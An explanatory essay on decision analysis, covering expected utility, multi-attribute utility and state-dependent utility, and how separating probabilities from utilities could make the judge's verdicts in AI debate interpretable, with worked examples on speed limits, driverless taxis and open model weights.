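# Separating Probabilities from Utilities: Decision Analysis as a Model for AI Debate on Policy

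## What decision analysis and AI debate are

Decision analysis is a set of methods for making hard choices by breaking them into parts. An analyst asks how likely each outcome is under each option and, separately, how much each outcome matters, then combines the answers to rank the options. AI debate is a much newer proposal for supervising AI systems, in which two of them argue about a question and a person who knows less than either decides which one won. Both are relevant to a common problem in policy arguments, where people who disagree often cannot say what they disagree about.

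Suppose a town is considering lowering the speed limit on its main roads from 50 to 30 kilometres an hour. Ana is for it and Ben is against it. Ana talks about children hit by cars, and Ben talks about people who drive to work. Perhaps Ana expects the lower limit to prevent twenty serious injuries a year and Ben expects it to prevent two. Or perhaps they both expect twenty, but Ben thinks preventing them does not justify adding ten minutes to every driver's day. They may argue all evening without finding out which it is, because "the town would be safer" sounds like a prediction, but people usually say it to mean that the town would be safer by enough to justify the change. Accident records from similar towns could help with a disagreement about the number of injuries, but not with one about how many minutes an injury is worth.

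### Where decision analysis came from

The theory began with Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician. In work published in 1931, he showed that an observer can infer a person's probabilities and utilities from the gambles the person prefers, as Smith and von Winterfeldt (2004) recount in *Decision Analysis in Management Science*. Suppose Ana has no preference between winning £100 if it rains tomorrow and winning £100 if she draws a red ball from an urn in which 30 of the 100 balls are red. Then her probability of rain is 0.3, even if she has never thought of it as a number. A utility is a number that measures how desirable an outcome is, and choices among gambles reveal utilities in much the same way.

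In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions will choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Their proof took the probabilities as given. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed that if a person's preferences satisfy his axioms, both probabilities and utilities can be derived from those preferences.

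People do not reliably obey these axioms. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais published an example in which many people, Savage among them, made choices that broke them. Savage later found another way of looking at the example and changed his choices to fit the theory. Decision analysts similarly offer expected utility as help for people who want to choose more consistently than they do unaided, rather than as a description of how people choose. Smith and von Winterfeldt note that the practical test is whether decision makers find this help useful.

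The practice dates from the 1960s, when Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer at Harvard and Ronald Howard at Stanford began to apply the theory to business problems. Howard put the name "decision analysis" into print in 1966, and Raiffa had arrived at it independently. In *Decision Analysis*, a memoir of those years, Raiffa (2002) recalls that his fellow statisticians at Columbia had objected violently to probabilities that came from judgment instead of data. Savage's reply to people who disliked building on them was "Better to construct a building on shifting sands than on a void." Even sympathisers doubted that real experts would supply such probabilities, so Raiffa, Schlaifer and their students asked experts, mostly design engineers and marketing specialists at DuPont and Ford. The experts cooperated readily, but the ranges they gave contained the true value only about a third of the time,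 when they should have contained it half of the time.

### The steps, and who answers which question

*Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) divides decision analysis into four steps. First, the analyst identifies the decision maker, the options, the decision maker's objectives, and an attribute for each objective, which is a scale that measures how far an option achieves it. The town might use serious injuries per year and minutes of travel per driver per day. Second, someone identifies the possible consequences of each option and estimates their probabilities, using any mix of models, data and expert judgment. The third step is to express the decision maker's preferences as a utility function. Finally, the analyst calculates the expected utility of each option and does a sensitivity analysis, varying the inputs to see which of them would change the ranking.

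The two middle steps call for different people. Traffic engineers know something about injuries at 30 kilometres an hour, but they have no special standing on how the town should trade injuries against time. That is for the council, or the residents it represents, to decide. French and Argyris (2017), in *Decision Analysis and Political Processes*, call the two sides "Science" and "Values", with "Science" covering all kinds of knowledge, including economics and the humanities. Phillips (2025), in *Decision Analysis for Practitioners*, after more than fifty years in the field, still has the analyst ask what expertise the probabilities need and what possibly different expertise the trade-offs need.

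In 1975 Keeney thought the handling of preferences was the weakest part of decision analysis. Simulations already produced probabilities for each option, but the decision maker then weighed the results in his head. Much public policy is still made this way, with a long technical annex followed by an informal judgment.

One of Phillips's own cases illustrates how the full procedure can help resolve a dispute. The managing director of a British manufacturer wanted to redesign the firm's best-selling product, which had nearly killed a user. The board refused through eleven months of presentations. Phillips built a decision tree, a diagram of the choices and the uncertain events that might follow each, and the managing director took it to the next meeting. When directors disputed probabilities and financial figures, a computer recalculated the result with the numbers they preferred. The old product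 came out ahead only when three changes were made together, and no director believed all three. The board approved the redesign that day without agreeing on the inputs, because much of what they had been arguing about made no difference to the choice. This is a consultant's account of his own success, and the directors had one company's interests in common.

Most public decisions involve several attributes, and multi-attribute utility is the part of the theory that deals with them. Raiffa traced it to the summer of 1964 at RAND, an American policy research institute, where he found reports that neglected competing objectives because, in his phrase, "the hard drove out the soft". A multi-attribute utility function assigns a single number to a bundle of consequences, such as twelve injuries together with forty minutes of travel. To build one, the analyst needs a utility scale and a value weight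 for each attribute. The weight is the share of overall utility gained by moving that attribute from its worst to its best level in the range considered. If the attributes meet certain independence conditions, the decision maker never has to compare more than two of them at a time. Keeney tried this with the nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and who had to balance unmet requests from doctors against blood passing its legal lifetime of 21 days. Keeney reports that the questioning went smoothly, although the nurse had no scientific training. Keeney and Raiffa published the full theory as a book in 1976.

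A town has no single person whose preferences can settle a decision. French and Argyris stress that the theory describes one decision maker, and that citizens share far fewer aims than the members of a firm do. Structured decision making is a form of decision analysis for such groups. Specialists estimate the consequences of each option, and participants, who may include residents, companies and campaign groups, weigh them. Otto and Lee (2026), in *Add a Little Structure to Your Decision-Making*, list the usual steps under the acronym PrOACT: problem, objectives, alternatives, consequences and trade-offs. Gregory, Failing and colleagues (2012), in *Structured decision making*, a guide to environmental choices, insist that the procedure informs the people who decide, and that it neither can nor should make the decision itself. It is also often less mathematical than standard decision analysis.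 French and Argyris observe that workshops with the public seldom calculate expected utilities and mostly explore how participants would balance conflicting objectives.

### AI debate

AI debate comes from a different problem. A common way to train an AI system is to have people judge its behaviour and to reward what they prefer, which works only while people can tell good behaviour from bad. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way past that limit. Two AI debaters each answer a question. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. One debater's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The system learns by playing against itself, as programs for the board game Go do. Because human time is expensive, a model that predicts human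 verdicts can replace the judge most of the time, and this model can be weaker than the debaters.

The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, honesty is the winning strategy even for debaters who know far more than their judge. Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited service takes two weeks. If Alice has no reply, Bali wins, and the judge has not had to learn everything about either place. The debate follows only one path through an enormous tree of possible arguments, but two strong debaters will each have chosen the arguments that best support their side, so the result is evidence about the rest of the tree.

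Irving and colleagues support this with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. A judge who can only do quick checks can settle problems in the class NP by looking at one proposed answer, without a debate. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class most computer scientists believe is much larger. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that human judges are not algorithms. People may believe whatever they already wanted to hear. A reader who accepts that debate works for telling a cat from a dog in a photograph could still doubt that it would talk anyone out of a mistaken moral conviction.

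### One verdict, two judgments

Even the holiday debate mixes facts with tastes. The judge can look up how long a passport takes, but whether Bali is too hot depends on the judge's taste. In the version in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019), one debater objects to the heat and the other replies that the judge prefers too hot to too cold, which is a claim about the judge's own values. That is harmless for a holiday, since people know whether they like heat. But in a debate on the speed limit, a debater could tell the judge that she would surely give up ten minutes a day to spare a child, and she might agree mainly because the argument was well put. The sample instruction for judges in the 2018 proposal also mixes facts with values, since it awards the win for "the most useful true thing", and what is useful depends on what the judge wants.

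Suppose the judge hears both sides and votes for the lower speed limit. She may now expect more injuries at the old limit, or she may now care less about drivers' time. The verdict is the same either way, so if she is wrong, nobody can tell whether she misjudged the injuries or the value of drivers' time.

There is also no answer key to mark her against. Irving and Askell point out that an experiment on debate has to use questions whose true answers the experimenter knows, since otherwise the experimenter can't measure whether the honest side won. Injuries can at least be counted. Estimating the new limit's effect on them takes care, because nobody observes the same town with the old limit still in place, but evidence can accumulate. That evidence can't show whether the town was right to accept slower journeys, and two people who accept the same accident figures can still disagree about it.

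The obvious remedy, which predates AI debate, is to give the judge only the factual part. In *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values*, Mazur (1981) considers a "science court" in which the two sides of a controversy over technology would argue a factual claim before judges. His example is whether drinking five gallons of apple juice a year harms people. Even this question is awkward for a court to judge, because it is hard to demonstrate that an effect does not exist.

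Irving and Askell write that human values are entangled with a large number of facts, and that "we cannot cleanly separate facts from values when building ML models". For instance, a rule that mentions gender requires a model that recognises gender accurately, and they cite commercial classifiers that misidentified the gender of 1% of white men and up to 34% of black women. Similarly, a system that learns from people's answers to questions about what is "better" will learn both that rain falls from clouds and that many people dislike it.

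Decision analysts can grant nearly all of this, because they need to separate facts from values only for one decision, after someone has listed the options and fixed the attributes. Once the council defines a serious injury as one that keeps a person in hospital overnight, engineers can estimate how many the new limit would prevent without first settling what an injury is worth. But facts and values are still entangled in the definition, which leaves out the old man who no longer dares to cross the road. In *An Assessment of Decision Analysis*, Howard (1980) discussed a similar criticism, that taking a problem apart and putting it back together may distort it or squeeze out "soft" or "fragile" considerations. Irving and Askell also rely on a rough division of labour. Ideally, they say, a system would learn about the world from books and the internet, and use human answers to tell good patterns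 from bad. How much a rough separation loses is still in dispute, and probably varies from one decision to the next.

The two ideas might also fit together because expected utility is a sum. Irving and colleagues worry about questions that depend on many considerations at once, because a debate follows a single line of argument. They expect no difficulty when the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but are unsure about other cases. If a judge had already said how much injuries and minutes matter to her, the debaters could spend their time on whichever number in the sum they disputed.

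But the engineers in an ordinary decision analysis answer because an analyst asked them, and the analyst can rephrase the question and ask again. AI debaters answer in order to win, and they have to persuade the person whose values are supposed to count. Which parts of decision analysis still work when the experts are AI debaters and the decision maker is their judge?

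## How probabilities and utilities are kept apart and put back together

Decision analysts collect probabilities and utilities separately, then combine them with the expected utility formula. For an option a,

EU(a) = Σ p(x | a) · u(x)

Here x is a possible outcome, p(x | a) is its probability if the decision maker chooses a, and u(x) is its utility. Σ means adding up over all the outcomes. The best option is the one with the highest total. The engineers can revise p and the council can revise u without consulting each other.

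Utilities are usually scaled so that the worst outcome under consideration has a utility of 0 and the best has a utility of 1. An outcome then has a utility of 0.6 if the decision maker has no preference between getting it for certain and taking a gamble with a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst. The 0.6 describes her preferences, even though it looks like a probability, so an expert on traffic could not correct it.

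When outcomes differ in several attributes, the simplest way to get u is to score each attribute separately and add up the scores:

u(x₁, …, xₙ) = w₁·u₁(x₁) + … + wₙ·uₙ(xₙ)

In the additive form, each uᵢ runs from 0 at the worst level of its attribute to 1 at the best, and the value weights wᵢ sum to 1. The weights come from the decision maker's answers to questions about trade-offs.

### A city decides on driverless taxis

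Suppose a city council has to decide whether to permit driverless taxis now or wait. The two attributes it cares about are injuries and the mobility of people who cannot drive. Nobody knows whether the taxis would be safer than human drivers on this city's streets, so let p be the probability that they would be. Injuries have weight w, and mobility has weight 1 − w.

If the council permits the taxis, the injury score is 1 if they are safer and 0 if they are not, and the mobility score is 1 either way. If the council waits, injuries stay at their present level, which scores 0.6, and mobility scores 0. The two expected utilities are

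permit: w·p + (1 − w)

wait: 0.6·w

Permitting is better when w·p + (1 − w) is greater than 0.6·w, which simplifies to

p > 1.6 − 1/w

A council that sets w at 0.8 should permit the taxis if it thinks they have more than a 35% chance of being safer. With w at 0.9 it should want more than 49%. Below w = 0.625 the threshold is negative, so permitting is better even if the taxis are certain to be more dangerous. The threshold also never rises above 0.6, because w can't exceed 1. Anyone who puts p higher than that should permit the taxis, however much they care about injuries. (This ceiling comes from the score of 0.6 for present injuries, which is itself a value judgment. A council that was more afraid of making things worse might score the present at 0.9, and then the ceiling would be 0.9.)

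Now put Ana and Ben on the council.

| Ana | Ben | Votes | What the dispute is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.7, w = 0.8 | p = 0.2, w = 0.8 | Ana permits, Ben waits | Facts |
| p = 0.4, w = 0.8 | p = 0.4, w = 0.9 | Ana permits, Ben waits | Values |
| p = 0.45, w = 0.8 | p = 0.3, w = 0.9 | Ana permits, Ben waits | Both |
| p = 0.9, w = 0.6 | p = 0.65, w = 0.95 | Both permit | Nothing that affects the vote |

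If they disagree only about p, agreeing on any value for it would lead them to vote the same way. Safety data won't bring their votes together when they disagree only about w, unless it changes p a lot.

When Ana and Ben differ about both the probability and the weight, Ana would switch to waiting if she adopted either of Ben's numbers, but Ben would switch only if he adopted both of hers. If he took only her probability of 0.45, he would still be short of the 0.49 he requires. If he took only her weight, he would require 0.35, but his probability is 0.3. A crux is a claim that would change which option you prefer if you changed your mind about it, and people on opposite sides of a vote can have different cruxes. Whether the taxis have a 30% or a 45% chance of being safer is a crux for Ana but not for Ben, so winning that argument would win the vote for Ben but not for Ana.

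In the last row they disagree widely about both numbers, but they could stop arguing and vote. The directors who approved the manufacturer's redesign without agreeing on its inputs were in a similar position.

### When the parts do not simply add up

This arithmetic assumes that injuries and mobility contribute separately to utility. A third councillor, Carla, might object that dangerous taxis do little for anyone's mobility, since sensible people won't ride in them.

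An analyst can test for this with two coin tosses. In the first, heads brings both safe streets and good mobility, and tails brings neither. In the second, heads brings only safe streets, and tails brings only good mobility. Both tosses give an even chance of safe streets and an even chance of good mobility. The additive form requires Carla to be indifferent between them, and between any similar pair of tosses with other levels of the two attributes. This condition, called additive independence, means that only the chances for each attribute taken by itself matter to her, not which levels occur together. Carla's preferences violate it because she prefers the first toss.

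The multiplicative form allows for her view. For two attributes it is

u = w₁·u₁ + w₂·u₂ + c·w₁·w₂·u₁·u₂

and for any number of attributes

1 + c·u = (1 + c·w₁·u₁)(1 + c·w₂·u₂) … (1 + c·wₙ·uₙ)

The weights no longer have to sum to 1. Each is now the utility of having one attribute at its best level and all the others at their worst, and c is set so that the outcome with every attribute at its best has a utility of 1. If the weights sum to less than 1, c is positive and the attributes reinforce each other. If they sum to more than 1, c lies between −1 and 0 and the attributes partly substitute for each other, as a bus line and a tram line along the same road would.

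Suppose Carla gives injuries a weight of 0.8 and mobility 0.05, with the remaining 0.15 counted only when she gets both benefits. Permitting is then worth 1 if the taxis are safer and 0.05 if they are not, and waiting is worth 0.48. She should permit if p, the probability that the taxis are safer, is above about 0.45. Under the additive form, with the same 0.8 on injuries, the threshold was 0.35. Her view of how safety and mobility combine raises the threshold by about ten percentage points, and safety data can't show whether that view is right.

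Keeney gives two conditions that together lead to either the additive or the multiplicative form when there are three or more attributes. Preferential independence means that the trade-off a person would make between two attributes does not depend on the levels of the others. Utility independence means that her ranking of gambles on one attribute does not depend on the levels of the others. It is enough for one attribute to be utility independent of all the rest, and for its trade-off with each of them to be preferentially independent. With only two attributes, each has to be utility independent of the other. Carla can meet that condition, since she may rank gambles on mobility in the same order on safe streets as on dangerous ones, even though she cares less about the result on dangerous ones.

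A reservoir manager probably wants more rain when the reservoir is low and less when it is about to overflow. If so, her ranking of gambles on rainfall reverses as the water rises, and no choice of weights and c can represent that.

Keeney and Nair (1976), in *Evaluating Potential Nuclear Power Plant Sites in the Pacific Northwest*, checked these conditions in a real decision. A group of 21 public utilities in Washington state wanted sites for a nuclear plant, and the analysts compared nine candidates on six attributes, including extra annual cost, nearby population and harm to salmon. They asked the project team what extra annual cost, combined with the loss of all 100,000 salmon in a river, would be as bad as an extra $40 million a year with no salmon lost. The team answered $20 million. The analysts asked this with the other four attributes at their best levels and again with them at their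 worst. After more comparisons of this kind, they concluded that the trade-off did not depend on the other attributes.

Salmon losses needed more careful treatment because each stream has its own genetic line of fish, so losing 2,000 fish from a stream of 2,000 is worse than losing 2,000 from one of 50,000. The analysts therefore combined the number of fish in the stream and the percentage lost into a single attribute, which is one way to handle two measures that interact. The weights added up to more than 1, including 0.40 for cost and 0.36 for population, so the study used the multiplicative form.

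That choice gave the specialists more to estimate. The additive form requires only the probabilities for each attribute on its own, while the multiplicative form also requires knowing which levels tend to occur together. Keeney and Nair's team discussed this and assumed that the levels of different attributes were probabilistically independent at any given site.

The study also shows how easily experts can end up making value judgments. Specialists in each discipline estimated the probabilities, and five members of the project team set the trade-offs from what they thought was the electric utilities' point of view. But the analysts also asked specialists for the utility scale of each attribute. The team's biologist judged that a middling ecological impact was as bad as a gamble with a 60% chance of no impact and a 40% chance of the worst one. That is a judgment about how much damage matters,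 and expertise in wetlands gives nobody special authority to make it. The weights, at least, mattered little here, since the ranking of the sites stayed essentially the same when Keeney and Nair moved each weight as far as they could without changing the order of importance.

### Why choices alone do not reveal beliefs

In all these cases an analyst asks for probabilities and utilities separately, whereas Ramsey and Savage wanted to infer both from a person's choices. By Ramsey's reasoning, Ana's probability of rain was 0.3 because she was equally willing to bet on rain or on drawing a red ball from the urn.

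But this assumes that the £100 prize is worth as much to her on a wet day as on a dry one. Suppose her roof leaks, and money is worth twice as much to her if it rains. If p is her probability of rain, the bet on rain is then worth 2p to her. The bet on the red ball is worth 0.3 × (1 + p), because 1 + p is the average value of the money over wet and dry days. The two bets are worth the same when p is about 0.18, so the same choice as before now reflects a much lower probability of rain.

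Decision theorists call this state-dependent utility. A state is a way the world might turn out that the decision maker does not control, such as rain, and the utility of a given result may depend on it. Write u(x, s) for the utility of result x in state s, and p(s) for the probability of the state. Now choose any positive number k(s) for each state and define a new set of probabilities and utilities:

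p′(s) = p(s)·k(s) / N, where N = Σ p(s)·k(s)

u′(x, s) = u(x, s) / k(s)

Dividing by N makes the new probabilities sum to 1. When p′(s) multiplies u′(x, s), the k(s) cancels, leaving p(s)·u(x, s)/N. Every option's expected utility is therefore its old value divided by the same N, so the ranking of options does not change. The economist Edi Karni has often made this point, for example with the philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin in *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000).

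In the taxi example, using the additive form with w at 0.8, suppose Dora puts p at 0.4. For her, permitting is worth 1 if the taxis are safer and 0.2 if they are not, and waiting is worth 0.48 either way. Her expected utilities are 0.52 for permitting and 0.48 for waiting. Emil puts p at only 0.25. But his daughter works for the taxi company, which will close its office in the city if its cars prove no safer than human drivers, whether or not the council permits them. He would then move away with her, so everything that happens in the city matters half as much to him in that case. His expected utilities are 0.325 for permitting and 0.30 for waiting, which are Dora's divided by 1.6. The same ratio holds for any other option, so they will always vote alike. Anyone who assumed that outcomes in the city mattered equally to Emil in both states would conclude that he gives the taxis a 40% chance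 of being safer.

The game theorist Robert Aumann put the problem to Savage in a letter of 8 January 1971, published in 1987. His example was a man whose wife faces an operation that will either cure or kill her. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) develops this example into several cases in which the husband, Mr Smith, is a surgeon and his wife wants his professional opinion of her chances. An analyst tries to infer his opinion from his bets.

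Sometimes the analyst could detect the problem from Mr Smith's bets. Suppose he thinks success and failure equally likely but would become more cautious with money if his wife died, so that a sum x has utility x if she lives and √x if she dies. With $1 at stake he doesn't mind which way he bets, but with $100 he prefers to bet on success. These preferences break one of Savage's axioms. But suppose that after her death he would just enjoy everything half as much. His bets then satisfy all of Savage's axioms, and the analyst will conclude that he puts the chance of success at two-thirds, when he puts it at a half. If money would mean nothing to him after her death, the analyst will conclude that he thinks her death impossible.

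This can happen without grief. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane published an example in 1990 that depends only on exchange rates, and Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, retells it briefly. Suppose £1 will buy $1 if a certain party wins an election and $2 if it loses. A woman is indifferent between a small bet that pays £1 if the party wins and one that pays £1 if it loses. An analyst who counts in pounds concludes that she gives the party a one-half probability of winning. An analyst who counts in dollars values the same prizes at $1 and $2, and so concludes that she gives it a probability of two-thirds. Each analyst has assumed that one currency has the same utility in both states, but they can't tell from her choices which currency does, if either.

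### Replies, and what they leave for a debate judge

Savage's answer was to describe the outcomes more fully. Mr Smith might win $50 and his wife has died, or win $50 and she has lived. If those count as different outcomes, utility need not depend on anything further. This is good advice in ordinary practice, where an analyst who hears about Emil's plans can add them to the description of what might happen. It works less well for inferring beliefs from choices, because Savage's method then requires Mr Smith to rank impossible options, such as one that gives him $50 and a living wife even if the operation fails.

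Some economists would leave the probability and the utility multiplied together, since the product is enough to predict many kinds of behaviour. Baccelli objects that the product doesn't help someone who consults an expert to find out what the expert believes. Jacques Drèze considered people who can influence the event in question, as an archer can influence whether he hits the target. Under some assumptions, their choices do reveal their beliefs. Baccelli's later paper adds that, under similar assumptions, choices can also reveal the beliefs of some people who don't maximise expected utility, such as someone who considers several sets of probabilities and judges each option by the set that makes it look worst. For people who do maximise expected utility and can't affect the event, choices alone still don't reveal their beliefs.

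Other replies use hypothetical questions. In *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983) require a person's actual preferences to be consistent with those she would have if the states had certain stipulated probabilities. This did not fully solve the problem because, as Karni and Mongin point out, the stipulated probabilities are arbitrary and the method does not guarantee a unique answer. Karni and Schmeidler designed a better method, which was generalised in *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016). The person ranks lotteries over combinations of a state and a prize, such as a 70% chance of "$50 and the operation has succeeded" and a 30% chance of "$100 and it has failed". Because the lottery specifies the probabilities, her own beliefs play no part and the ranking reveals her utilities. Her ordinary preferences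 reveal the products of probability and utility. Provided the two rankings agree within each state, dividing these products by the utilities gives her probabilities, at least for states in which she still cares what she gets.

But nobody can make Mr Smith actually choose between a world in which the operation has a 70% chance and one in which it has a 40% chance. He can only report which he would prefer. Baccelli argues that any complete solution has to go beyond choices in some such way. More recently, Tsakas (2026), in *Belief Identification by Proxy*, proposes adding a second uncertain event in which the person has no stake once the state is fixed. How much the state matters to her then doesn't affect how she bets on the second event within that state. Her bets reveal how likely she thinks the second event is in each state, and Tsakas shows how to derive her beliefs about the states themselves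 from these probabilities. The method requires a suitable event and much more information from the person than a single yes-or-no answer.

An AI debate on a policy produces a single yes or no. If Dora is the judge and votes to permit the taxis, and everyone knows that her weight on injuries is 0.8 and that her utilities do not depend on the state, her vote shows that she puts p above 0.35. If nobody knows her weight, her vote shows only that her p is above 1.6 − 1/w for some unknown w. If her utilities may also depend on the state, even a lifetime of verdicts would not distinguish her from Emil. A model trained to predict such verdicts could be right every time and still give no indication of whether the judge thinks the taxis are safe. To check her factual beliefs against evidence, someone has to ask for them separately from her values.

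Two questions would be enough to tell Dora and Emil apart. The first is how likely the taxis are to be safer, and Dora answers 40% while Emil answers 25%. The second is whether they would permit the taxis if the true probability were some given number. As that number rises, Dora switches from waiting to permitting at 35% and Emil at about 21%.

The decision theorist Robert Nau has described answers like these as "unsubstantiated verbal reports", and people can give them carelessly or dishonestly. Dora's vote provides some check on hers, however. Her two answers imply that she should vote to permit, since 40% is above 35%. If she votes to wait, either one of her answers was wrong or the analyst has left out something else about the taxis that matters to her.

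## Finding the factual beliefs inside stated values

Asking a judge about her values separately from her beliefs doesn't help much if her stated values rest on unchecked beliefs. Suppose a government is deciding whether an AI company may publish the weights of a new model. Weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. Ana, who is advising the government, says she values keeping model weights closed. An analyst could record this as a value and ask how much it matters compared with cost. But if Ana found out that closing the weights protected nobody, she would probably stop caring whether they were closed.

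### Asking why something is important

Keeney argued in *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992) that people usually compare their options before working out what they want, and that they should do the reverse. To work out what they want, they have to separate their ends from their means. A fundamental objective is something a person wants for its own sake in the decision at hand, while a means objective is something she wants because she believes it leads to a fundamental objective.

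In a column of the same title for oil and gas engineers, Keeney gives the example of a pipeline. Following authorised safety procedures is a means to good construction, which is a means to fewer accidents. Fewer accidents may save lives, protect the environment and keep the pipeline running, which brings in revenue and reduces the cost of repairs.

An analyst finds such a chain by asking a person why an objective is important, then asking the same about each answer until the person says that it simply is important. Whenever the person answers that one thing leads to another, they are making a causal claim, which can be true or false.

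Some answers are not causal. For example, preventing children's deaths on the road is important because it is part of preventing deaths on the road, which needs no evidence. The textbook writers Clemen and Reilly, quoted in *Techniques for Generating/Eliciting a Hierarchy or Network of Objectives* (2018), therefore use further questions. "What do you mean by that?" elicits the parts of an objective, "Of what more general objective is this an aspect?" elicits the whole it belongs to, and "How can this objective be achieved?" elicits the means to it.

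When the analyst asks Ana why closed weights are important, she says that they stop criminals from removing the model's safeguards. That matters because fewer people could then get the model's help in making a biological weapon, so there would be fewer attacks, and fewer people would die. Asked why that is important, she says that it just is. Her chain depends on at least these claims:

| Ana's reason | What has to be true |
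|---|---|
| Criminals can't remove the safeguards | Nobody steals the weights, and users can't get around the safeguards of a closed model |
| Fewer people get help with a weapon | No model that is already public would help them as much |
| There are fewer attacks | Would-be attackers lack the knowledge a model could give them, and don't also lack materials or laboratory skill |
| Fewer people die | Closing the weights doesn't hold back defenders, such as vaccine researchers, more than attackers |

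If Ana is 80% sure of each row, given the rows above it, she should be only about 41% sure that closing the weights saves lives in the way she describes. Ben, who wants the weights published, may care about deaths as much as she does but reject the second row. His own position may also rest on a chain of predictions. When he says that openness is important, he may mean that small firms will pay less for AI, or that outside researchers will find dangerous faults sooner.

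### Counting one concern twice

Suppose the government gives a weight of 0.4 to preventing deaths from attacks and 0.6 to spreading the model's benefits, and these are its only fundamental objectives. If keeping the model weights closed scores 1 on preventing deaths and 0 on spreading benefits, and publishing them scores the reverse, publishing scores higher overall, 0.6 to 0.4. Now suppose someone adds "keep model weights closed" as a third objective with a weight of 0.3, and scales the other two down to 0.28 and 0.42 so that the total is still 1. Keeping them closed now scores higher, 0.58 to 0.42, although nobody has changed their mind about deaths or benefits.

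Keeney warns against this double counting in his pipeline example, where he keeps means objectives out of the final evaluation. Double counting also protects a mistaken belief from evidence, because closing the weights would still receive its 0.3 even if every row of Ana's table turned out to be false.

Including a means objective among the attributes can also make it look as though someone's values can't be added together. According to *Value-Focused Thinking*, when preferences violate the independence conditions, the analyst has usually overlooked a fundamental objective or treated a means as one. Carla, the third councillor, may be an example, since her objection rested on a prediction that sensible people wouldn't ride in dangerous taxis. She wants people who can't drive to get where they are going, and permitting the taxis is a means to that.

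Suppose the attribute is the number of extra trips such people make, and Carla expects dangerous taxis to bring only a quarter as many as safe ones. With additive weights of 0.8 for injuries and 0.2 for trips, permitting the taxis is worth 1 if they are safer than human drivers and 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 if they are not. The multiplicative form gave the same values, so she still needs a 45% chance that the taxis are safer to favor permitting them. But part of what looked like a value judgment is now a forecast, which passenger numbers from another city could correct. If dangerous taxis brought as many extra trips as safe ones, her threshold would fall to 35%.

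### Scales that stand in for something else

Once the analyst has found the fundamental objectives, the next step is to choose an attribute to measure each one. Some objectives have a natural scale, such as deaths per year or profit in dollars. For others the analyst has to construct a scale, perhaps from 0 to 4, with a sentence describing each level. A proxy scale measures something else that the analyst believes is correlated with the objective, such as tonnes of emissions instead of cases of illness, or downloads of a model instead of attacks.

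Even choosing a natural scale involves a value judgment. In Keeney's example of saving lives, a scale that counts deaths gives equal weight to preventing the death of a ten-year-old and that of an eighty-year-old. Keeney puts the years of life lost at 66 for the ten-year-old and 6 for the eighty-year-old, so a scale that counts those years gives eleven times as much weight to preventing the child's death.

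Valuing a proxy also involves a factual assumption. Suppose a thousand tonnes of emissions cause r cases of illness, and preventing a case is worth v dollars to someone. Preventing a thousand tonnes should then be worth r × v to her. If she says it is worth $300,000, she may be thinking of 3 cases at $100,000 each or 30 cases at $10,000 each. An analyst who knows only the product can't tell which, like the analyst who had only Mr Smith's bets, so an overestimate of r will look like a strong preference for clean air. Proxies are common. Analysts used radioactive releases in choosing US nuclear waste sites and fish biomass in planning British Columbia's dams.

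Keeney and Raiffa suspected that people could not reliably make the inferences that a proxy requires. Fischer, Damodaran and colleagues (1987), in *Preferences for Proxy Attributes*, tested this by having each participant weigh the cost of pollution controls against pollution-related illness, and also against the level of emissions, which served only as an indirect measure of illness. A person's judgments about illness imply how much emissions should matter to her, given how emissions affect illness. Nearly everyone gave emissions more weight than that, enough to make their choices substantially worse in a simulated policy decision.

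Fischer and colleagues considered three explanations. People might treat emissions as if they would cause the most likely amount of illness, or as if they would cause the worst amount. Or they might rely on a general feeling about how important each objective is, without working out how much of one they would give up for a given amount of another. The data strongly favoured the third explanation. A judge who reasoned this way and was very worried about terrorism might give a heavy weight to the number of downloads, even if she thought hardly any downloads led to attacks.

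The obvious remedy is to measure the objective itself. *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* (Keeney and Gregory, 2005) recommends five properties of a good attribute, and directness is one of them. Direct measurement isn't always possible, since the decision maker may have to work with attributes that someone else chose. For that case, *Using Attributes to Predict Objectives in Preference Models* explores having her name her own objectives, predict from the given attributes how well each option would achieve them, and state her preferences among the objectives separately. Experts can then check her predictions without judging her preferences.

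A single proxy can also hide several objectives. In *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking* (MIT Sloan Management Review), Keeney observed that people usually compare air pollution standards by parts per million of each pollutant. If they asked the people affected what they cared about, they would also hear about health, visibility and jobs.

### The objectives people leave out

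An analyst can ask "why is that important?" only about objectives that someone has mentioned. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, measured how many objectives people leave out. They asked MBA students, who had recently chosen a business school, to list every objective relevant to that choice. The students then saw a master list of 28 objectives, ticked the ones that were relevant to them, and marked which of these they had already listed in their own words. The 62 students who followed the instructions ticked 13.6 on average, but had thought of only 6.0 of those unaided. 71% of students had missed at least one of the five objectives they ranked highest.

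Students might have ranked their own ideas too high to avoid looking foolish, so in the next experiment Bond and colleagues had 70 executive MBA students pick their ten most important objectives and rank them a week later. On average, the students had thought of 6.6 out of 14.3 objectives, and 35% had missed the one they ranked first. For the last experiment, Bond and colleagues recruited students who were still choosing a summer internship and gave them a week to think about their objectives, with a reminder halfway through. The 28 who finished had thought of 6.8 out of 14.8 on average. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated the importance of the objectives they had missed at 6.8 on average, compared with 7.4 for the ones they had listed.

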